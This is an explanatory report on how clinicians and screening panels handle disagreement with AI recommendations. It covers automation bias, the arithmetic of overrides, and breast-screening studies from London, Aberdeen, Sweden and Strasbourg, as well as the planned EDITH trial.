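# How human reviewers handle disagreement with AI recommendations in healthcare, finance and telecoms

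## Disagreement between a reviewer and a machine: terms and arithmetic

Hospitals, insurers, lenders and phone companies increasingly run a case through software before a person decides it. The software produces a score, a flag or a proposed decision, which the person can accept or reject. Most measurements of what happens when the two disagree come from healthcare, and a few come from finance. The material on telecoms is mostly rules.

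Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, faced such a disagreement in the emergency room. The hospital's computer system had flagged a newly arrived elderly woman for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and the protocol called for immediate intravenous fluids. Scientific American reports that when Hart examined her, he saw a dialysis catheter. A large dose of fluid can overload dialysis patients because their kidneys are failing. According to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, the supervising nurse told Hart to follow the protocol anyway, and the plan changed only when a nearby physician intervened.

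### Four outcomes

The *reviewer* is the person who holds the decision and sees the machine's output before it is final. (Hart saw the problem but did not hold the decision, which was half his trouble.) The *recommendation* is that output, whatever form it takes, and an *override* is a decision that goes against it. Since a recommendation is right or wrong, and the reviewer follows or rejects it, every reviewed case ends in one of four ways:

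| | Reviewer follows it | Reviewer rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation is right** | Correct use | Under-reliance |
| **Recommendation is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct override |

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too readily on automated output and to discount evidence against it. The EU's AI Act names it as a hazard of human oversight. It leads to over-reliance, which produces two kinds of error. A *commission error* is acting on a wrong recommendation, as Hart would have done by starting the fluids. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Omission errors belong in the same table cell as commission errors if the absence of an alert counts as a recommendation to do nothing, but they are much harder to find because there is no alert to log. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject machine advice that would have improved the decision,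 and it leads to under-reliance.

Each cell describes a single decision, and one decision does not prove that a reviewer has a habitual tendency. For example, a reviewer can have good reasons for rejecting a recommendation that turns out to be right.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) sorted decisions into these four cells. In the experiment, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, told friendly from enemy aircraft by the shape of the wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. A comparison group of 702 young people with some university education, from nine countries, had done the same task three years earlier. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%.

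By the study's count, both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is probably too high, because it seems to include people who had the right answer from the start and kept it. The study counted people as following advice only if they switched to it, and its 1,592 trials for the comparison group are about as many as all the easy rounds with AI advice combined. The experiment did not cover omission errors, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers.

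### A thousand cases

Take 1,000 yes-or-no cases. The AI is right in 90% of them, and the reviewer, working alone, in 80%. Suppose that their errors are independent, meaning that a case which fools the AI is no likelier than any other to fool the reviewer. Then:

- both are right in 720 cases (0.9 × 0.8);
- only the AI is right in 180 (0.9 × 0.2);
- only the reviewer is right in 80 (0.1 × 0.8);
- both are wrong in 20 (0.1 × 0.2).

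The reviewer and the AI disagree in 260 cases. In another 20 they are both wrong, and nobody notices because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are the same. If the reviewer lets agreements stand, review can change the outcome only in the 260 disagreements. A reviewer who settles a share *p* of them correctly makes 720 + 260*p* right decisions, while following the AI gives 900. Review therefore beats the AI only if *p* is above 180/260, a little over 69%.

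This standard is hard to meet because the reviewer's initial opinion is wrong in more than two-thirds of disagreements, and the reviewer has to work out which ones. Tossing a coin to settle every disagreement would give 850 right decisions, more than the reviewer alone would make but fewer than the AI alone would. Any reviewer who settles between 31% and 69% of disagreements correctly would also score between the two.

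A more accurate AI sets an even higher standard for the reviewer. If the AI is right 99% of the time and the reviewer is still right 80% of the time, they disagree in 206 of 1,000 cases, and the AI is right in 198 of those. The reviewer now has to settle more than 96% of the disagreements correctly to improve on the AI alone, at least by this way of counting.

**Correlated errors.** Independence is a generous assumption. A blurred scan or a misleading record can fool both parties, and a reviewer who has already seen the recommendation may drift towards it. Keep the two accuracy rates fixed and vary only the number of cases that both get wrong:

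| Cases both get wrong | Disagreements | AI right in | Share reviewer must exceed | Best possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 200 | 67% | 1,000 |
| 20 (independent) | 260 | 180 | 69% | 980 |
| 60 | 180 | 140 | 78% | 940 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | cannot be done | 900 |

The more the reviewer's errors overlap with the AI's, the less often the two disagree, and the less often the reviewer is right when they do. In the last row, the reviewer shares every one of the AI's mistakes, so review can only do harm. A second opinion is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first, which is a separate matter from how accurate it is.

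**Unequal harm.** So far every mistake has counted the same. Suppose instead that half of the 1,000 cases are real (a tumour, a fraud), that the AI and the reviewer are each as accurate on real cases as on unreal ones, and that a miss does 10 units of harm and a false alarm does 1. In 130 of the 260 disagreements, only the AI says yes, and 90 of those cases are real. In the other 130, only the reviewer says yes, and 40 are real. Dismissing these 130 cases would miss the 40 real ones and do 400 units of harm, while acting on all of them would raise 90 false alarms and do 90 units of harm.

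The best simple rule is now to act whenever either the reviewer or the AI flags a case. This rule settles only half of the disagreements correctly and gets 850 cases right, fewer than the AI alone, but it cuts the total harm from 550 units to 240. It raises *sensitivity* (the share of real cases caught) from 90% to 98% and lowers *specificity* (the share of non-cases correctly cleared) from 90% to 72%. An engineer can make the same kind of trade-off within the AI system by changing its *operating point*, the score above which it flags a case.

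The best way to handle a disagreement depends heavily on how common real cases are. If only 10 in 1,000 are real, the reviewer says yes and the machine says no in about 179 cases, and on average fewer than one of those is real. Acting on all of them makes sense only if a miss is more than 220 times as bad as a false alarm. Another way to settle disagreements is *arbitration*, in which a further reader or panel makes the final decision, as in breast screening.

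**Private knowledge.** Hart did not need to be better than the software at spotting sepsis in general, because he had seen a catheter. Suppose again that costs are equal and errors are independent, but that in 50 of the 260 disagreements the reviewer knows some fact that the system lacks, and is right in 45 of those. In the other 210, the reviewer is right in only 35. Overall accuracy is unchanged, but the reviewer can now do well by overriding the AI in the 50 cases and following it in the rest. This policy settles 220 disagreements correctly, or 85%, for a total of 940 correct decisions.

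But the gain disappears if the reviewer also overrides the machine on ordinary hunches in 60 of the other cases. Of those overrides, 10 will be right and 50 wrong, which brings the total back to 900. The case for human review in this example therefore depends mostly on whether the reviewer can distinguish knowing a fact the machine lacks from having a hunch.

### What an override rate means

The override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject, is easy to compute but very hard to interpret. For example, two clinics could each review 1,000 recommendations and have an override rate of 1%. In the first, the system is right in 990 cases, and careful reviewers catch eight of its ten errors but reject two correct recommendations, which leaves four wrong decisions. In the second, the system is right in 900 cases, and reviewers accept nearly everything with little scrutiny. They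 object only ten times, correctly each time, which leaves 90 wrong decisions.

So a low override rate is equally consistent with an accurate system and an inattentive reviewer. A higher rate is no more reassuring. In the original thousand cases, a perfect reviewer would override 80 times. A reviewer who overrode 80 cases at random would have the same 8% rate but get 836 cases right, fewer than the 900 from accepting every recommendation.

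The override rate also depends on how difficult it is for the reviewer to override a recommendation. Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, was sure that a sepsis alert was wrong because it did not account for her patient's leukaemia. Hospital rules told nurses to follow the protocol, and she needed a physician's approval to depart from it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*. If nurses on such a ward rarely override alerts, they might agree with them, or they might have given up challenging them.

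Raees and Papangelis (2026) make a similar complaint about research practice in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice appropriately. Eight reported how often participants agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often participants switched their answer after seeing its advice. Neither measure shows whether participants were right to agree or switch. To determine that, a researcher needs the person's first judgement, the AI's recommendation, the person's final decision and the true answer. Without the first judgement, the researcher can't distinguish a reviewer who corrected a mistake because of the AI's advice from one who was already right.

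Most workplaces do not have all four. They often learn the correct answer late or never. For example, a lender who refuses an application does not learn whether the applicant would have repaid. One alternative is to test reviewers on cases with known answers. The second *International AI Safety Report*, an evidence review by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), mentions "reliance drills" of this sort, in which an organisation periodically checks whether its staff rely too heavily on AI.

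### How common is automation bias?

Nobody has a good general figure for the rate of automation bias. Bengio and colleagues find evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. They note that its size and persistence seem to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, and that researchers have little access to data on how people use these systems in practice.

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experimental studies from 2015 to 2025, with 19,774 participants in total. Eleven studies concerned healthcare, three concerned finance and none concerned telecoms. Nearly half of the participants came from a single study of 9,000 people, which supplied the comparison group for the West Point cadets. The review included only studies that focused on automation bias or over-reliance. It is a good guide to what increases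 or reduces the bias, but it can't be used to estimate how often the bias occurs in ordinary work.

Estimates of how much wrong advice affects reviewers' judgement vary widely. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, cites an earlier meta-analysis in which wrong advice from clinical software raised the likelihood of a wrong judgement by 26%. For a clinician who would otherwise err in 20 of 100 cases, that means about 25 errors. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a much larger effect in an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms. When the suggested category was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and to 46% among very experienced ones. But the researchers simulated the AI and set up the test to mislead the radiologists, making the first ten suggestions correct to build trust and then making 12 of the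 next 40 wrong.

Reliance on AI recommendations also seems to vary by profession and task. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small experiment with mostly nurses, found that participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations even though they trusted them less on average. Its discussion contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied mostly on themselves. A clinic could plausibly have staff who rely on AI too much, staff who rely on it too little, or both.

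Romeo and Conti conclude that people over-rely on recommendations more when the recommendations are hard to check and when the people are busy. Professional experience partly protects them. The evidence on time pressure is more mixed than their summary implies. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites one study in which time pressure increased dependence on automation and another in which it reduced that dependence.

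In the best-known experiment on effort, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online workers checked greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to supply the right one. The extra work made people accept more wrong figures, which is the finding Bengio and colleagues cite, but it also made them less likely to reject figures that were right. Overall accuracy was slightly higher with the extra work (68% against 66%), but the difference disappeared once Beck and colleagues adjusted for who the workers were and how long they took. Making overrides more laborious reduces both good and bad ones, so the net effect depends on how many of each there would otherwise have been.

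In the same experiment, people with a more favourable view of AI missed more of its errors. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no clear difference, but it was only 75 pence.

The two reviews disagree about accountability. Bengio and colleagues list it among the factors that automation bias seems to vary with, and mention increasing it as a remedy that researchers have proposed outside AI. Romeo and Conti write that it "lacks empirical support". Their evidence is also thin, consisting of an earlier review and one experiment in which 93 people chose job candidates with an AI dashboard. Stressing the participants' responsibility did not make them check more carefully, but warning them that the system could err did. Telling people they are responsible is weaker than holding them responsible, and an experiment with no consequences cannot test the effect of the latter, so whether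 accountability reduces automation bias remains an open question.

Three of the 35 studies found no automation bias. Their participants, who included 124 police officers and a group of mental health practitioners, tended to accept advice that matched what they already believed and to doubt the rest. Romeo and Conti suspect that this does not generalise, since other studies show people following wrong advice that they claim to distrust. If the three studies are right about some workplaces, though, the danger there is that the reviewer and the machine make the same error, which a procedure for settling disagreements would not catch.

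### Do people and AI do better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two combined. They compared performance using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. Combinations beat people alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect, but fell short of the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23.

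Like the coin-tosser in the thousand cases, the combination did better than the reviewer but worse than the best available option. The result also depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination fell 0.54 short of the AI where the AI was better, but beat both by 0.46 where people were better.

Two experiments by one team, described in the meta-analysis, show both patterns. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. If people's errors and the AI's were independent, the earlier arithmetic implies that people settled about 60% of disagreements correctly and needed about 69% to match the AI alone. In classifying photographs of birds, people scored 81%, the AI again 73% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to distrust advice about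 it. This is a guess, but it fits the arithmetic, in which the combined score depends on how often people settle disagreements correctly.

Most of these experiments predate current systems, and the average loss was not stable even then. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, points out that the loss disappears if one counts only the studies from 2022–23. The team behind the earlier analysis found the loss again in an October 2026 update on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). The update covers 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of whichever of the two did better alone by 0.35.

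The evidence for the shortfall comes from only 171 of 1,955 measured effects, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. AI agents also searched for the studies and extracted the data, and the human checks on their work were small. Still, two largely separate bodies of research now suggest the same conclusion, and there is little reason to assume that adding a reviewer makes a strong system more accurate.

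It would also be a mistake to read the averages as a case against review, because they leave out the two conditions under which the thousand cases came out in the reviewer's favour. When an experiment shows the participant and the AI the same picture, the participant can't draw on something the AI hasn't seen, such as a dialysis catheter. A standardised accuracy score also doesn't account for the difference between a miss and a false alarm.

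People could also do jobs other than judging a finished recommendation. In the 2026 data, human-AI combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, and the 2024 analysis found just three experiments that set such a division in advance. In over 95% of the systems covered by the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its answer and a person made the final decision.

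## Breast screening: a panel decides when the reader and the AI differ

British breast screening had a way to settle disagreements between two human readers before anyone proposed replacing one of them with AI. The National Health Service (NHS) invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every three years. Zhang (2026), in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, cites University of Cambridge figures that about 2.1 million women are screened a year and that fewer than 1% of the images show signs of cancer.

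### How double reading works

A first reader, such as a radiologist or a specially trained radiographer, looks at the images and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. A second reader then does the same. If neither wants a recall, she gets the all-clear and another invitation three years later. What happens otherwise depends on the screening centre, because each one chooses its own rule for arbitration:

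- Some centres arbitrate disagreements only. When both readers want a recall, the woman goes straight to the clinic.
- Others arbitrate every proposed recall, including those on which the readers agree.

Arbitration can cancel a recall that one or both readers recommended but can't add one that neither recommended, so it raises specificity and lowers sensitivity somewhat.

In double reading, the two readers are often not fully independent. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined five NHS services in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. In four of them, the second reader could see the first reader's opinion.

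When AI replaces the second reader, its yes or no takes the place of that person's, and the local arbitration rule applies as before. But one person rather than two now clears most of the women. The AI also reaches its result without the first reader's opinion, which leaves more room for the two to differ. And the panel gets no argument from it, only boxes around suspicious areas. (The NHS's screening software requires a reason for each recall, which the AI that Kelly and colleagues tested does not supply.)

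### Testing AI with real panels

In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), people arbitrated when the reader and the AI differed. Most earlier studies of AI as a second reader either ignored arbitration or simulated it. The researchers ran a Google system on the old mammograms of 50,000 women from two London centres, most of them screened in 2016. The system could not process 8.7% of the cases, for example those with breast implants, and a few records were incomplete, which left 45,602 women.

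The study compared two ways of reading the same mammograms. The "human arm" used the first and second readers' original decisions. The "AI arm" kept the first reader's decision and replaced the second reader's with the AI's. Whenever the centre's rule called for arbitration, two present-day readers arbitrated the case anew. A total of 22 readers completed 8,732 arbitrations, none of which affected a patient's care.

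Each pair looked at the mammogram and any from the previous screening round. In the human arm, they then saw paperwork with the opinions and sketches of both original readers. In the AI arm, they saw only the first reader's paperwork, together with the AI's boxes, so they always knew when AI was involved. They did not see the AI's score for each box. The readers had 13.5 years of experience on average, but only one had used AI before. Their training in the system was a ten-minute video and 100 practice cases with answers, followed by a short pilot.

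Warren and colleagues counted a woman as having cancer if later medical records showed a diagnosis within 39 months of her mammogram. This gave 723 women with cancer. The original screening had found 352 of these cancers. Another 136 were *interval cancers*, which are found between screening rounds, and 235 were found at the next round. Many of the cancers found later may not have been visible at the original screening, so the sensitivities look low. In the table's "before" figures, a woman counts as recalled if either reader wanted to recall her.

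| | Two readers, before arbitration | Two readers, after | Reader and AI, before arbitration | Reader and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all cancers | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| Found at the original screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Found at the next round | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

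The reader and the AI together put forward 473 women with cancer, 70 more than the two human readers did. After arbitration the lead fell to nine (356 against 347), which could easily be chance. The AI arm met the study's standard of being no more than 5 percentage points worse than double reading on both sensitivity and specificity. That margin is lenient for specificity, since a 5-point fall would have more than doubled the number of women recalled, but specificity did not fall.

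AI was a safe replacement for the second reader in this study, but the panels removed nearly all of its advantage in finding cancers early. Kelly and colleagues had simulated the replacement with the same Google system and data from 115,973 women, and estimated that it would detect 17.7% more cancers. When real people arbitrated, the detection rate rose from 7.6 to 7.8 per 1,000 women, or about 3%. Forecasts of what AI will add to a screening service need to account for people overruling it.

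### Fewer readings, more arguments

The AI halved the number of screening reads for the women whose images it could process. The others would still need two human readers, so the total number of reads fell by 46%. Arbitrations rose by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283.

The increase was very uneven. Arbitrations rose by 142% (from 891 to 2,158) at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, and by 22% (from 2,558 to 3,125) at the centre that arbitrates every recall. The AI performed about equally at both, so the difference came from the human readers. At the centre that arbitrates every recall, the two readers had between them flagged about 11% of the healthy women, against 6% at the other, presumably because they knew that a panel would check every recall. Adding an AI to a centre whose readers flag fewer women creates many new disagreements. The matching numbers suggest that these are the same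 two centres as in the companion study. If so, the second reader at both could see the first reader's opinion, which probably matters too, because some of their earlier agreement may have been deference.

Warren and colleagues estimate the saving in reading time at 36% at one centre and 44% at the other, assuming that an arbitration takes as long as five ordinary reads. On the same assumption, their own counts give a saving of about a third at both centres, close to the 32% that Kelly and colleagues calculated. The extra arbitrations would cancel out the saving only if each took about 25 times as long as an ordinary read.

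However, some services let radiographers do screening reads but not arbitrations. In those services, the AI would free up radiographers but make more work for radiologists, and the UK has about 30% fewer radiologists than it needs.

The panel's workload also depends on the AI's recall thresholds, which can be badly set. In 2023 Kelly and colleagues ran the system silently alongside normal care at 12 London sites, using thresholds they had set on data from 2016. The AI recommended recalling 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recommended recalling 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the team made the thresholds stricter, which lowered the AI's rates to 6.7% and 10%. In live use, panels would have had to review the extra disagreements during those two weeks.

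### The 93 dismissed cancers

In the AI arm, the pairs overruled the AI on 93 women whom it had flagged and who had, or later developed, cancer. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, 28 were interval cancers, and 52 appeared at the next round.

The AI was often right about the woman but wrong about the place. Experts who took no part in the arbitration had outlined the true site of the cancer for 84 of the 93:

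- In 24 women the AI had marked the cancer and nothing else.
- In 20 it had marked the cancer and also some other spot.
- Four women had more than one cancer, and it had marked one and missed another.
- In 36 its boxes had missed the cancer altogether.

A pair that saw nothing malignant inside one of the boxes in those last 36 women was right about that box. A recall might still have helped some of these women, because the clinic could have found the real cancer by chance, but the panel could not have known that.

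The pairs said they were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the 93 cases, compared with 48% of all arbitrations in the AI arm. This adds little, since anyone who has just overruled a recommendation is likely to call it unsatisfactory. The number of wrong boxes is better evidence. It averaged 1.27 per case among the 93, compared with 0.52 among all women with cancer. A reader who has just found one box to be wrong may well give the next one less thought.

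Earlier mammograms seem to have played a large part in these decisions. Three-quarters of the 93 women had one for comparison, against half of all the women who went to arbitration in the AI arm. The pairs said the earlier mammogram changed their decision for 46 of the 93 women, about two-thirds of those who had one. The AI does not use earlier images, and more than half of the readers said they thought it was unreliable in cases that had them.

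Adam Hart had the same kind of private knowledge when he saw the dialysis catheter, but here it misled people. Readers find a spot reassuring if it looked the same three years ago. That is probably a good rule, and it may well explain many of the correct dismissals too, but it fails when a cancer grows slowly or was already there at the last screening.

### How many of the dismissals were reasonable?

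The pairs also dismissed the AI's flags on 2,307 healthy women, about 25 for every cancer they dismissed. Upholding every dismissed flag would make sense only if missing a cancer, in most cases for up to three years, were more than 25 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman. Many people would say it is, but upholding them all would also have more than doubled the number of women sent to the clinics. Nobody has shown that the clinics would then have found the cancers, especially those where the AI had marked the wrong spot.

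The panels dismissed the AI's flags on cancers that screening had originally missed about as often as its flags on healthy women. By itself, the AI flagged 27% of the interval cancers and 29% of the next-round cancers, about 105 women in total. The panels dismissed 80 of these flags, roughly three-quarters, and 74% of the flags on healthy women that came to arbitration. They did far better with cancers that the original screening had found, dismissing only 13 of the roughly 300 that the AI had flagged, although some of those cases went straight to the clinic without a panel.

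This suggests that most of the 80 dismissals were reasonable, because the pairs could see nothing that distinguished these women from the healthy ones. The 13 are harder to justify, since other readers recalled the women after looking at the same images. Even these may have little to do with AI, because the panels in the human arm also dropped 26 of the 352 cancers found at the original screening.

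The 24 women with a single, correct box are in between. The AI had marked only the right spot, and two experienced readers had looked there and said no. But unlike the experts who outlined the cancers, the pairs did not know there was one to find. If the plain mistakes are the 13 plus however many of the 24 had something visible, the total is between 13 and 37 of the 93. The experts also graded how visible each cancer was, and sorting the 24 by that grade would narrow the range considerably.

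Warren and colleagues suggest improvements including an AI that uses earlier mammograms, fewer stray boxes, a confidence score for each box and feedback to readers on how their cases turned out. They also mention sending the AI's most confident flags straight to the clinic. That would catch some of the dismissed cancers by taking the decision away from the panel, which avoids under-reliance on the AI more than it corrects it.

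### An extra check in Aberdeen

In the GEMINI study, run in and around Aberdeen in 2023, a panel faced a similar question with live patients (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*). Two people read each mammogram and arbitrated as usual, without seeing any AI output. If they cleared a woman whom the AI system, Mia, would have recalled, two or three senior readers reviewed her mammogram again with the AI's marks visible.

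This happened to 1,345 of the 10,889 women. The senior readers recalled 55 of them and found 11 cancers, on top of the 106 that routine screening had caught. Four of the 11 were in women whom ordinary arbitration had decided not to recall.

The panel rejected 96% of the AI's extra flags and spent no more than 30 seconds on most cases, but the details suggest that the readers were paying attention. They recalled fewer than 1% of the women whose cases took up to 30 seconds and 31% of the few whose cases they discussed for more than two minutes. One in five of the women they recalled had cancer, about the same as in routine screening. They also had instructions to recall women for subtle changes as well as plainly suspicious ones.

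It isn't yet known how many cancers they dismissed, because the three-year follow-up is not available. In more than half of the dismissals, the reason was that nothing had changed since the last mammogram, and the same reasoning seems to have misled the London panels. If cancers were as common among the 1,290 women whose cases were dismissed as among the comparable dismissals in London, there would be about 43 cancers. This is only a rough guess at what the follow-up might show, because the software, the instructions and the patients were all different.

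GEMINI's results also depend heavily on the operating point. A stricter setting would have sent 896 women to the extra review instead of 1,345 and missed only one of the 11 cancers.

### Do panels hold AI to a higher standard?

ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial with nearly 55,000 women, allows a direct comparison between flags from radiologists and flags from AI. It ran from April 2021 to June 2022 and used Lunit's software, according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* Any flag from a radiologist or the AI led to a consensus discussion.

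*Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*, in Radiology Business, reports that the panels recalled 14.2% of the women whom only one radiologist had flagged, but 4.6% of those whom only the AI had flagged. Yet 22% of the women recalled after an AI flag had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those recalled after a radiologist's flag. Per 1,000 women flagged, the panels therefore found about ten cancers from 46 recalls when the AI had raised the flag, and about five from 142 recalls when a radiologist had.

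The averages do not prove that the panels should have recalled more of the women whom the AI flagged. The panels might have correctly picked out the few who had cancer and turned away the rest. To show that the panels were too strict, one would need to know how many of the women they turned away had cancer. But the figures make it hard to defend how the panels treated their colleagues' flags, which they upheld three times as often as the AI's while finding half as many cancers.

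The London data show the same pattern. Arbitration upheld the flags on 21 of the 51 interval and next-round cancers that at least one of two human readers had flagged. When the AI replaced the second reader, arbitration upheld 31 of 124. The AI only marks a box on the image, whereas a human reader at least leaves a written opinion or a sketch.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) found that readers who worked alone were similarly suspicious of AI. Four radiologists in Strasbourg reviewed the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. They could see a first reader's marks and could keep, delete or add to them. The first reader was either an AI or one of five other radiologists.

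Final decisions were less accurate when the AI read first (80.8% correct) than when a radiologist did (85.0%), because at the chosen operating point the AI raised more false alarms. But second readers were better at correcting the AI's mistakes than the radiologists'. After accounting for whether the first opinion was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when that opinion came from the AI. The same scepticism also led second readers to reject 13 of the AI's correct flags, while they rejected none of the radiologists'.

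The researchers also told the second readers in half of the cases, chosen at random, whether the first reader was a person or an AI. The second readers corrected a mistake in 19.1% of the readings where they knew and 13.6% where they did not. The paper's abstract attributes the difference to knowing that the first reader was an AI, but the figures seem to pool AI and human first readers, so they show a benefit from knowing which kind of reader came first.

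These radiologists were also open to suggestion. They upheld 201 of the 394 false alarms that the first readers, human and AI together, had raised. The conditions were artificial. The readers had no earlier mammograms to consult, and their decisions would have meant recalling about one woman in five in ordinary screening, compared with one in 25 in London.

### Readers who trusted a blank screen

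An eye-tracking study of NHS readers, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite problem. Ten readers with a median of 14 years' experience read 60 mammograms, then read them again six weeks later with the AI's marks on the screen. The researchers had picked the cases so that the AI was wrong on nearly half of them.

In 14 of the cases the AI had failed to mark a cancer. The readers' median sensitivity on these was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. The extra misses are omission errors. The cameras also recorded slightly fewer fixations with the AI, 0.44 a second instead of 0.47. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers, who took this as a sign of "reduced search effort". The change in eye movements was small compared with the change in decisions, so the readers may have seen some of these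 cancers and dismissed them.

The other 14 errors were false alarms, in which the AI marked healthy tissue as suspicious. Readers unexpectedly did better on these, with specificity rising from 21% to 39%. The researchers concluded that people can dismiss a false mark more easily than they can make up for a missing one. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, they advise manufacturers to prioritize reducing misses, but without adding more marks, because these slow readers down.

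Another possible explanation is that the readers flagged less of everything the second time. A different experiment, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used a test set in which half of the women had cancer. Radiologists had flagged 34% of these women in ordinary screening. In the experiment, radiologists flagged 59% without AI and 46% with it. With AI, their sensitivity fell from 84% to 78% and their specificity rose from 67% to 85%. Readers flag more women when a test set contains many cancers, and AI seems to reduce this effect.

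If this happened to Taib's readers, some of the lost sensitivity came from a return to normal caution rather than misplaced trust in the AI. The study can't separate the two because all the readers read without AI first. But a return to normal caution is unlikely to explain the whole loss, because a fall of 32 points is much larger than a fall of six.

Other evidence supports the basic finding. In a Milan study that AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* describes, radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice about a third of the time. In the eye-tracking study *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI support, and they spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. This shift in attention should help when the AI has marked the right areas, but it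 could do harm when the cancer is somewhere else.

### Why some studies find too much trust and others too little

Taib's readers relied too much on AI, while the London and Swedish panels may have relied on it too little. These results can be reconciled because the two groups were responding to different things. Taib's readers were still searching the image, and they took the absence of a mark to mean that there was nothing to find. The panels had to decide whether to believe a flag the AI had already raised. Either mistake means that a woman with cancer is not recalled.

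The panels also had good reason to be sceptical. Their job is to weed out false alarms, and in London 93% of the cases they arbitrated involved healthy women. Reviewers who routinely dismiss flags, and are nearly always right, will sometimes dismiss a cancer. The same panels also relied on the AI too much at times, upholding 817 of its wrong flags on healthy women, so it makes little sense to describe a group of reviewers as simply trusting or distrusting AI.

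Test conditions exaggerate some of this. Two-thirds of the cases in Taib's study were cancers, and the AI had missed a third of those cancers. In the companion NHS study, the Google system caught 91% of the cancers that screening had found. Readers in a real clinic would therefore rarely encounter a visible cancer that the AI had left unmarked, though that rarity may also make it harder for them to stay alert.

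Arbitration can't correct a reader who goes along with the AI when it leaves an image unmarked, because there is no disagreement to settle. The London and Aberdeen studies avoided this problem by having people record their opinions before they saw any AI output. That safeguard depends on the order in which reviewers see information rather than on how the panel behaves.

### The EDITH trial

A much larger trial, Early Detection using Information Technology in Health (EDITH), should show how this works in practice, but it has no results yet. The government announced it in February 2025, and BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported that it would start that April. But recruitment began in November 2026, at Cambridge University Hospitals, the first of 30 planned sites, according to The New Statesman's *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026). The NHS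 will invite nearly 700,000 women to take part (The Cancer Letter, *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial*, 2026).

The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), sets out three groups, to which the researchers assign whole clinic days at random:

- Two people read the mammogram, as now.
- One person reads it, and AI takes the place of the second reader.
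- AI goes first and rates the likelihood of cancer as low or high. One person then reads the low-likelihood cases and two people read the others, all of them knowing the AI's result.

A human panel arbitrates disagreements about a recall. In the third group, the panel also reviews any case with a very high AI score, whatever the readers think, but it can still dismiss the AI's flag.

The third group also recreates the conditions that worried Taib and colleagues, because a single reader will know before looking at a case that the AI has rated it low-likelihood. The University of Warwick promises in its *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) that at least two human experts will make "final decisions about cancer detection". This presumably refers to recalls, because one person can clear a low-likelihood case alone.

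Each of the two ways of using AI must find at least one more cancer per 1,000 women than double reading does to count as a success on detection. It must also add no more than two recalls per 1,000 women. The researchers will record how often cases go to arbitration and how readers behave under conditions such as different AI thresholds and longer time on task.

The main analysis will come before the interval cancers are known, so it will not show how many of the dismissed flags were right. That requires more than three years of follow-up, and enrolment is due to run until November 2028, so an answer is unlikely before the end of 2031.

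## Physicians given wrong advice by a language model

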